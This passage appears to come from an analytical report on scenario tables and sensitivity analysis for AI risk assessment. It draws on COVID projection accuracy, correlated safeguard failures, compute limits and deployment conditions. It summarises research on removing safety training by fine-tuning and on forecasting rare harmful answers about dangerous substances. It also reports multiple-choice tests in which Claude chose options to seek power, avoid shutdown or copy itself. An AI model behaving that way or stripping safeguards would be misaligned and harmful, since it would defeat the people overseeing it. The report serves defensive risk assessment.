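All five misses were about vaccination. The designers bracketed vaccination coverage on 6 of 11 axes, but the properties of the virus, such as its transmissibility and severity, on all 8. People's behaviour seems to have been harder to predict than biology. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Howerton and colleagues could check vaccination against precise weekly counts, while for the virus they had only later estimates, which were uncertain. They were also fairly lenient when a scenario gave weekly vaccination figures, counting the axis as a success if it bracketed the truth in at least half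 of the weeks. Round 3 passed with 54%. A designer can always bracket more by choosing values further apart, so a high success rate is impressive only if the ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the designers had not foreseen became dominant and made the scenarios' assumptions wrong, on average 22 weeks into the projection (median 16). The teams also took five weeks on average to publish projections after finishing the scenarios, so readers had even less time to use them before the assumptions failed in those rounds. The Hub never released round 10 because Omicron appeared first.

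The designers learned from this. From round 13 on, they included the possibility of a new variant that could escape immunity, and no later variant invalidated those scenarios. In round 16 they described broad categories of variants instead of a particular one. Broad categories are less likely to be wrong, but they give hospitals less detail to plan with.

### Scenario error and model error

A projection can be right by luck if the errors in its scenario and its model cancel out. Suppose a model always overestimates hospital admissions by half, and its scenario assumes more vaccination than really happens, which lowers the projected admissions by a third. Since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, the projection matches the true number, but the model will still overestimate admissions by half the next time someone uses it with an accurate scenario.

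Howerton and colleagues therefore scored the two errors separately. To judge the models, they dropped the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had become dominant. For the other weeks, they kept the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened. Accurate 95% intervals would contain 95% of the real outcomes, but those of the combined projection from all teams contained 79% for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The typical single model's intervals contained only 40% to 42%. So the teams were too confident even when the assumptions were roughly correct, and combining their models partly corrected this.

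The projections were still useful. On a standard score for probabilistic predictions, they did 39% to 58% better, depending on the outcome, than assuming that numbers would stay the same. They did worse at turning points and correctly identified only 24% of the periods when numbers rose, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

The Delta variant shows why the separation matters. In rounds 6 and 7, the designers bracketed Delta's transmissibility, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people relaxing their precautions when cases were low. The errors were in assumptions that the table left to the models, so better values on the axes would not have fixed them.

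Some errors also seem to have cancelled out. If the models were sound, the most realistic scenarios should have given the best projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. As a better test, Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the old models with the values that turned out to be true. Any error that remains then comes from the model. AI developers could do the same if they kept their risk calculations in a form they could rerun.

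A set of scenarios can also be useful when its assumptions never come true. The Hub's first round included a scenario with no vaccination. Nobody expected that to happen, but the teams needed the scenario to estimate how much good the vaccines would do, so it would be wrong to count it as a failed prediction.

### How long does an AI scenario set stay valid?

No one seems to have tested AI scenarios as thoroughly as this. The closest thing to a check is the Government Office for Science's revision of its AI scenarios. The office built its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. It replaced the set fourteen months later because AI capabilities, investment and world politics had all changed a great deal.

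GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty and lists the scores it changed. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively. In the scenario about mass job losses, GO-Science raised the adoption score from 3 to 5, because that many jobs could disappear only if many firms used AI. This change corrected the scenario's logic and had little to do with events. In the most extreme scenario, GO-Science lowered the safety score from 4 to 1, partly because it had merged the scenario with another one.

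The scores are hard to compare over time because the scale has also moved. In the 2026 set, a 1 for capability still means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. To check whether what happened fell within the range of the 2023 scenarios, a reader needs the original descriptions, and those must include something measurable.

The OECD's scenarios are simpler and vary mainly along one axis. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the first, as summarised by the newspaper The Northlines, capabilities stay largely unchanged, and in 2030 AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours. GO-Science published its scenarios only four months later, but even in the slowest ones AI completes some tasks that would take an experienced person days. The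 two organisations therefore disagree about the lowest plausible level of progress, and policymakers who use only the GO-Science set will not prepare for a complete halt.

How quickly such values go out of date depends on how fast the thing they describe is changing. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. If this pace continues, a table whose highest value is *k* times the present one will be out of date after about

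3 × log₂ *k* months.

If the highest value in a table were ten times today's, the actual value would pass it in about ten months, or in six months if it were only four times today's. During a year's delay before publication, the actual value would grow by a factor of about 15.

This is only a rough guide, since the measurements cover software tasks at partial reliability, and the rest of the economy changes more slowly. Other assumptions last longer. Next year, for example, a provider will still be unable to monitor a model running on somebody else's computer, however capable the model becomes. A reasonable rule would be to review capability values at least every six months, and values for laws, habits and access less often.

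Scenarios with dates are easier to check. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a lack of data holds AI back in 2026, models still make basic reasoning errors, and US investment stalls. GO-Science reports that funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025 and that AI systems already surpassed experts in some fields in 2026. The scenario has not come true so far, but this doesn't discredit the whole set, which includes other futures because any one of them might not happen.

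*AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI that speeds up its own development, describes many steps along a single path. Supporters like this because critics have to say which step they find implausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the sceptics' reply that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. By April 2026, the scenario's authors had moved their median estimates later, towards 2030, as new evidence came in.

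Such evidence can appear at any time, so it may be better to tie revisions to events than to the calendar. Howerton and colleagues treated a round as overturned once an unforeseen variant caused more than half of infections. They set this threshold afterwards, but AI scenario writers could set theirs in advance. They might agree to revise the scenarios when measured task lengths pass the highest value in the table, or when someone publishes the weights of a model that every scenario had assumed would stay private.

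## What does varying one assumption at a time miss?

Users of a completed table usually want to know how uncertain its result is and which assumptions are responsible. In an uncertainty analysis, analysts vary the inputs and measure how widely the result spreads. Sensitivity analysis then divides that spread among the inputs. This helps analysts decide what to measure next, because an assumption that accounts for most of the spread is worth investigating, while one that contributes almost nothing can keep a fixed value.

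### The usual table

Most people do sensitivity analysis by changing one assumption at a time. They calculate the result with every input at its central value, move one input to its low value and then its high value, put it back, and go on to the next. With *k* inputs, this takes 2*k* + 1 calculations.

CDC's planning scenarios provide the numbers for an example. The share of transmission that comes from people with no symptoms at the time depends on three percentages in CDC's table. With the best estimates from scenario 5, it is 62%. Moving each percentage in turn to the lowest and highest values in the table gives these results:

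| Input changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections that never cause symptoms | 15% | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Relative infectiousness of those people | 25% | 55% | 100% | 65% |
| Transmission before symptoms, among the rest | 30% | 47% | 70% | 77% |

The answer can fall well outside the table's range of 47% to 82%. It is 33% with all three inputs low and 91% with all three high. Relative infectiousness can also matter much more than it does in the table. If 70% of infections never cause symptoms and the others cause only 30% of their transmission before symptoms, raising relative infectiousness from 25% to 100% moves the answer from 56% to 79%. That is 23 percentage points, compared with 10 in the table. The infectiousness of people without symptoms matters more when there are more of them.

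An advantage of varying one assumption at a time is that the analyst knows which one caused a change in the result. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that complicated models are less likely to crash if the analyst stays close to settings that already work. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, see those crashes as a reason to move several inputs together, because the crashes expose errors in the model. They also suggest that analysts may avoid doing this because the result could then range from a large loss to a large gain, which would displease a client.

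### The ball in the cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, give a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If each of three inputs is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations form a cube. The one-at-a-time points are the centre of the cube and the middle of each face, none of which is near a corner. They all lie within a ball that just touches each face and fills about half of the cube.

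With *k* inputs, the ball's share of the cube is

π^(*k*/2) / (2^*k* Γ(*k*/2 + 1)),

where Γ is a function that extends the factorial to fractions. This is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three, 16% for five and 0.25% for ten. With ten inputs, 99.75% of the possible combinations are therefore outside the ball. There are 1,024 corners, each about three times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. Even 0.25% is, as *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out, a very generous upper bound, because the one-at-a-time points only lie on a cross inside the ball.

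The geometric argument shows how much of the cube one-at-a-time analysis leaves unexplored, but not whether the model behaves unexpectedly there. Any finite set of points, even a thousand spread evenly over the cube, fills none of its volume, so the points an analyst has tried should be judged by how well they reveal what the model does elsewhere. In a linear model, each input adds a fixed amount per unit whatever the other inputs are, so one-at-a-time analysis is enough, as Saltelli and colleagues accept. Eleven calculations completely describe a linear model with ten inputs.

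Saltelli's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article in the Barcelona university research magazine UABDivulga, gives the example of a chemical reaction that may be explosive only under a particular combination of conditions. Someone who changes one condition at a time will not find that combination.

### How common is the problem?

To find out, Saltelli and colleagues searched a database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They found about 6,000 and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. Some papers counted in more than one field, so 324 were left to review. They discarded 44, mostly because they contained no analysis of the right kind, and kept 280.

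Of these 280 papers, 34% changed one input at a time and 41% used a global method, which moves inputs together or repeats the changes from many starting points. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. They include 24 papers that did only an uncertainty analysis, although the search was for sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the 280 papers had a clearly linear model, while 61% had a nonlinear one.

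The preprint *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) lists 57 papers in which the researchers definitely changed one input at a time in a nonlinear model. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear, so the number of flawed papers depends on how one treats these.

| Treatment of the 125 unclear papers | Share flawed |
|---|---|
| Count them as sound | 57/280 = 20% |
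| Leave them out | 57/155 = 37% |
| Count them as flawed | 182/280 = 65% |

The 20% is the safest figure, because the 65% counts poor reporting as a wrong method. The published abstract instead gives 42%, which matches the totals by field, where one paper can count several times. UABDivulga's article gives a much higher figure, 96%, but the study behind it was a search for the names of global methods, done without reading the papers. That search may have missed researchers who used a simple global method, such as a scatterplot of random runs, without naming it.

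The reviewers had long argued for global methods, so they were not neutral, but a more recent review of a narrower field found a similar pattern. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, examined 131 papers on real options models, which value the freedom to delay or change an investment. Of these papers, 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two, and only four papers used a global method. Yet even the simplest of these models multiply price by quantity, so those two inputs interact.

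### Two safeguards

Multiplication is also common in safety calculations. In this example, which has invented numbers, an AI developer has two safeguards against misuse. The model refuses harmful requests, and a separate filter checks its answers. People make a million attempts at misuse, and an attempt succeeds only if both safeguards fail. Each safeguard fails 1% of the time if it works as intended, and 50% of the time if attackers have found a general way around it. If the failures are independent, the number of successes is 1,000,000 × *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure probabilities:

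| | Filter fails 1% of the time | Filter fails 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fail 1% of the time | 100 | 5,000 |
| Refusals fail 50% of the time | 5,000 | 250,000 |

An analyst who starts with two working safeguards and weakens one at a time will report 100 successes when both work and 5,000 when either one is weakened. Each weakness seems to add 4,900 successes, so a reader might expect about 9,900 when both safeguards are weakened. The true number is 250,000, about 25 times as many. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is 240,100 successes.

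The table's results depend on the starting point. If the analyst starts with both safeguards weak and repairs one at a time, the table includes the 250,000 but not the 100. If each failure probability starts at its midpoint of 25.5%, the table gives 65,025 at the centre and 2,550 and 127,500 at the ends, so it includes neither extreme.

Readers of the simple table can fill in the missing cell in a few seconds, but only if they know that the calculation is a pure product. Each weakness multiplies successes by 50, so two of them multiply successes by 2,500, and 100 × 2,500 = 250,000. This works because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the model is linear on a logarithmic scale.

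### Dividing up the variance

With two inputs, a reader can see the interaction in the table. With ten, it helps to have a number for each input. The most common ones are Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. They divide up the variance of the result, which is the average squared distance from its mean. Write *Y* for the result and *Xᵢ* for one input. The first-order index is

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*).

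To calculate the index, an analyst fixes *Xᵢ* at some value and averages the result over all the other inputs, then repeats this for other values of *Xᵢ* and measures how much the averages vary. As Saltelli and colleagues explain, if the inputs are independent, the index is the fraction by which fixing *Xᵢ* would reduce the variance, on average.

Suppose each safeguard is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other. The expected number of successes is 65,025, with a variance of about 11.41 billion. The average is 2,550 successes if the refusals are strong and 127,500 if they are weak. The variance of these two averages is about 3.90 billion, so the index for refusals is 3.90/11.41, or 34%. The filter's index is the same. The two indices add up to 68% of the variance, and the interaction between the safeguards accounts for the other 32%.

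The total index adds to an input's own effect every interaction in which it takes part:

*S*ₜᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*),

where *X*₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except *Xᵢ*. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if people knew everything except *Xᵢ*. Here it is 34% + 32% = 66% for each safeguard. The two total indices add up to 132% because both include the interaction. If an input's total index is much higher than its first-order index, its effect depends on other inputs, and a one-at-a-time table is likely to mislead.

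These percentages depend heavily on the probabilities. A developer would be unlikely to release a model if each safeguard had an even chance of being weak. If that chance is 5% instead, the first-order indices fall to about 9% each and the interaction accounts for 83% of the variance. Both safeguards are weak in only 1 case in 400, but that case contributes 625 of the 1,190 expected successes. The one-at-a-time table is therefore least informative when each safeguard is probably sound, which is also when an assessor is most likely to find it reassuring.

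The scale used for the result also matters. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, warn that taking the logarithm of a result substantially changes what Sobol' indices mean. In the example with even odds, each safeguard would then account for exactly 50% of the variance and the interaction would disappear. Neither answer is wrong, but the plain count of successful attacks seems the better basis here because it is closer to what victims experience.

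### What if one weakness defeats both safeguards?

So far, the example has assumed independence in two ways. It multiplies the two failure probabilities, which is correct only if an attempt that gets past the refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the filter. It also assumes that learning that one safeguard is weak should not change our estimate of the other.

Safeguards can fail together, like the reactor pumps that a shared cause could disable. If two safeguards each fail on 1% of a million attempts, 100 attempts get past both when the failures are independent, but 10,000 do when the same attempts defeat both. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent and 1 in 10 if they always fail together.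 Dung and Mai also compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many failure modes are shared. Their analysis was theoretical, so it does not show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

There is better evidence of shared failures in computer programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, asked AI coding agents to write the same missile-defence program many times, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a preliminary test on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson found similar clustering in 1986 with 27 human programmers.

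Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. But the average would have fallen much further if the programs had failed independently. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, so the 115 coincidences expected under independence come to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it should have failed about 0.3 times on average instead of 131. An assessor who multiplied the separate failure rates would have been right to recommend the vote, but would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 400.

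Safeguards built on language models may have similar problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as capabilities rise. This evidence about safeguards is indirect, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models made the same mistake when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a filter built on one model will catch what another model misses.

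Dependence also changes the meaning of the indices. Go back to the even odds, and suppose that a trick that weakens the refusals often weakens the filter as well. Each safeguard is still weak half the time, but now the two tend to be weak together. To keep the example simple, the individual failures remain independent once the levels are set:

| | Levels independent | Levels agree 80% of the time | Levels always agree |
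|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are weak | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected successes | 65,025 | 101,040 | 125,050 |
| First-order index of each safeguard | 34% | 68% | 100% |
| Total index of each safeguard | 66% | 32% | 0% |
| Shapley effect of each safeguard | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the safeguards' levels always agree, testing the refusals also reveals the state of the filter. Each safeguard therefore seems to explain all of the variance, which gives it a first-order index of 100%. Its total index is 0%, because testing it after the other would add no information. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from a total index of zero that a safeguard doesn't matter. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the general problem that, with dependent inputs, the first-order effects can add up to more than the whole variance and the total effects to less.

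Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, recommend a measure from cooperative game theory, where it is used to divide joint earnings among players. If we learn the inputs one by one, each explains a further share of the variance. An input's Shapley effect is the average of that share over all possible orders. These effects are never negative and always add up to 100%, so they are easy to compare. However, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they cannot separate interaction from dependence. In the table, they stay at 50% while the expected harm nearly doubles.

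### Affordable remedies

The simplest remedy is to calculate every combination of low and high values, which statisticians call a full factorial design. Two safeguards require one more cell than the one-at-a-time table. CDC's five factors would require 32 columns, and ten factors would require 1,024. In a spreadsheet, even 1,024 runs take almost no effort. If each run takes a week of testing, the analyst can run only a fraction of the combinations. Half of a three-factor design takes four runs instead of eight, but the analyst then can't separate the effect of each factor from the interaction of the other two.

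Morris screening still changes one input at a time but repeats this from several random starting points. An input with a large average effect is important. If an input's effect varies a lot between starting points, it either interacts with other inputs or has a curved effect, and the method does not show which. In the safeguard example, weakening the filter adds 4,900 successes when the refusals are strong and 245,000 when they are weak. Two starting points are therefore enough to reveal the interaction if the refusals are strong at one and weak at the other.

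In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer runs the model many times, drawing random values for all the inputs each time. Every run provides information about every input, and a scatterplot of the result against each input often shows which ones matter. Analysts can also compare the inputs of the runs that ended badly with those of the rest, much as in scenario discovery. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that random runs by themselves show only how uncertain the result is, and that analysts still have to trace that uncertainty back to the inputs.

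Francom and Nachtsheim compared the costs on a model of how strongly a material resists deformation, which has ten uncertain inputs:

| Method | Runs of the model | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive screening design, a compact three-level design | 25 | The most important inputs and their main interactions |
| Morris screening | 44 | The most important inputs, with signs of interaction |
| Sobol' indices from an emulator | 1,000 | Percentages for inputs and interactions |
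| Sobol' indices calculated directly | 2,000,000 | Nearly the same percentages for single inputs |

An emulator is a fast statistical approximation that analysts fit to a limited number of runs and then use in place of the model. In this case one input alone explained about 70% of the variance, and all of these methods identified it. With 25 runs, the screening design also found the two interactions that stood out in the emulator's results. That is encouraging for analysts who can do only a few runs, although a model with a single dominant input is an easy test. The two million runs were more than necessary, since the direct method was already accurate to two decimal places at about a hundred thousand.

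Some of the budget for testing AI safeguards is well spent on testing them together. If a developer measures the refusals and the filter separately and multiplies the failure rates, the result is correct only if the two fail independently, which neither test checks. If testers attack the complete system, they measure the joint failure rate directly, including the effect of any weakness the safeguards share. They may need many attempts, because if the true joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successes. But if the same attacks defeat both safeguards and the joint rate is 1 in 100, the test will find about 100 successes, which clearly shows that the safeguards don't fail independently.

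### Factors that are not in the table

All these methods, from the simplest to the most demanding, cover only the factors that somebody has chosen to vary. Saltelli and colleagues say that uncertainty in any other assumption remains unexplored. They also quote a warning that such an analysis measures the sensitivity of a parameter in the equation, not in nature. In the safeguard example, the number of attempts is fixed at one million, so it explains 0% of the variance, even though ten times as many attempts would mean ten times as many successes.

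That gap is easy to fix by adding a row, because the number of attempts is already in the formula. A gap is harder to fix when nobody has thought of the missing factor. For example, if a thief copies the model and runs it without either safeguard, all one million attempts can succeed, which is four times the worst figure in the table. Calculating every cell, or sampling the two failure probabilities a million times, would not have produced that number.

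## Which conditions of AI deployment are uncertain, and which fit in a table?

Eight deployment conditions matter for most AI systems and are candidates for the rows of a risk table: how much people use the system, who the users are and what they want, which tools and permissions the system has, how much computing power goes into each task, whether anyone retrains the model or publishes its weights, how many AI agents work together, which safeguards are running, and how well the outside world can defend itself. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, usually with tools.

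Developers can set some deployment conditions and measure others. Experts can at least agree on a range for some of the rest. They can only describe the remaining conditions in words, which makes those conditions hard to put in a table cell.

### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses three groups of conditions, which together make up a threat scenario. The deployment environment is the setting in which a model operates, the threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, and the enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. The paper applies a framework that the lab developed with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety.

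For cyberattacks, the laboratory describes three environments: anonymous criminal servers, a network of more than 50 hijacked computers, and a state's isolated servers with a private stock of undisclosed software flaws. It also distinguishes three kinds of attacker by whether they want to automate cheap attacks, break into well-defended targets, or run campaigns against many strategic targets at once. Combining the two lists gives nine pairs, without accounting for what the model can do.

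In one of its tests, Shanghai AI Lab gave models a computer with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access, and asked them to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The lab assumed an attacker with some knowledge who uses the model against known flaws. The test therefore fixed the environment and the threat source and measured only the capability. None of the 18 models crossed the lab's early-warning line for cyberattacks, but the test did not measure what a state agency could do with the same models and its own stock of undisclosed flaws. The result also went out of date quickly. The evaluation closed in July 2025, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026.

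*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Under this framework, risk becomes unacceptable when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. It recommends judging all four together instead of separately. That makes sense because the dimensions interact, but none of them has a unit, so two assessors who both call an environment "permissive" may mean different things. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding which rows a table needs than for filling them in.

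### Volume of use

Volume of use is the easiest condition to put in a table. Before release, providers can estimate a range from a trial or an earlier model, and after release they can count queries. They must then multiply the volume by a failure rate, which is harder to estimate.

Suppose, as an illustration, that testers send a model 1,000 queries and get no harmful answers. If each query has the same failure probability *p*, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest rate the testers cannot rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

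(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

A failure rate near 0.3% is therefore still possible. In ten million similar queries, that would mean up to 30,000 failures.

The true rate may be much lower. But a model that fails once in 10,000 queries also has a 90% chance of passing the test, and would then fail about 1,000 times in ten million queries. The testers would need about 30 million queries without a failure to lower the upper limit to one failure in ten million.

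Sometimes even one failure is too many, for example if an answer helps somebody make a chemical weapon. A model can be very reliable on each query and still be likely to fail at least once over many queries. If the chance of failure on each query is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With a failure rate of 1 in ten million, that chance is 63% for ten million queries and 86% for twenty million.

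### Forecasting rare behaviours

A harmless answer can still provide information about risk, because the same query might get a harmful answer next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to forecast from small tests. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the same query many times or, with less computation, calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence.

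Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set of queries will probably include worse ones. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest score among *n* queries should rise roughly linearly with log *n*. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

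In an example with invented numbers, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
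| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the forecast is that a million queries would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the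 danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, although the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

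The method, like the 0.3% calculation, assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues changed the number of queries but not their type, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new applications. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

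The method is still a clear improvement on counting failures, and developers can apply it to real queries from a trial. But it gives a failure rate for one population of users. If that population changes, the rate in the table may be wrong even if the query volume is right.

### Users, aims and tools

Developers can decide who gets an account, but not what people want to do with the model. They can study past requests, but these don't always reveal intent, since a student and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that assessors have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and write that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

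Ordinary aims can also change how a model behaves. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The probability of choosing that option depended on the system prompt, so a developer who tests a few hundred jobs may miss the one that causes trouble. Forecasts of the highest probability, based on a small sample of prompts, were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the error was 14 points for questions on which no prompt in the sample had made the bad option more likely than not, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. The model may also act differently in a real job than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

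Tools and permissions are easier to control, at least in the developer's own product. A developer can decide whether a model may read files, send email or spend money, and record each answer in the table as "yes" or "no". But 20 such permissions have about a million (2²⁰) combinations. Customers can also connect tools that the developer has never seen.

A tool can undo a safeguard. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues describe studies in which models trained this way were much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the material than models that developers had patched after training. But these models can still use dangerous information that a search tool finds for them. An assessor who tests the filtered model without a search tool, and the search tool with a harmless model, will miss this interaction.

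Measurement can help assessors decide which tools to test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn which tasks agents perform. Assessors can learn from such studies which combinations are common today, but not which ones somebody will build next year.

### Computing power per task

A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to work on them. Evaluators measure this work in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Every test limits tokens, time or steps, whether or not evaluators report the limit with the score. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, allowed 75 messages per task in its general tests of agents.

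McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much these limits matter. They compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. The models could use between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, this was 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they were told whether an answer was right.

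On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well beyond the usual token limits. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of what models can do as they improve. According to the news site The Decoder, models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated attack "The Last Ones". No model it tested completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. But when AISI measured how long a cyber task models can complete, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens, a twelfth of that amount. A reader who saw only those results could mistake a low token limit for a lack of ability.

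*Beyond Success Rate* and *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, both from 2026, found clear limits to how much extra computing power helps. In the second study, AI agents had to improve another model's benchmark score. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents spent extra tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

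Computing power fits in a table as a range. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate what almost anyone could do. A provider can cap the tokens for each task on its own service, but users may be able to get around the cap by splitting a task into smaller ones.

### Fine-tuning and open release

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Developers can forbid it on their own service or offer it under supervision. Once they publish the weights, they can no longer prevent or supervise it, and they can't take the weights back.

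Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with little effort. Tse and colleagues, who compile other researchers' findings, report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Customers who fine-tune a model on ordinary data can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

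One response is to use a bounding value, as reactor designers do. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing an open model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced group could extract from it. But such a group can also edit the weights directly, merge the model with another, train a new model on its answers, or combine these methods. Testers can try only the attacks they know, so the worst result they find is a lower limit on what such a group could extract.

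Giving each type of user a separate column is also risky. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. If one professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. The capability in their column then rises to that of the team's version, even though their own skills haven't changed.

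Developers have more than two options for releasing a model. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and its full weights came out only after safety evaluations. A table can easily give each stage its own column.

### From one agent to a team

The number of agents is also easy to write in a cell, but it leaves out much of what matters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a project manager divided the job among eight programmers, who could not message one another. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated most setups about 30 times.

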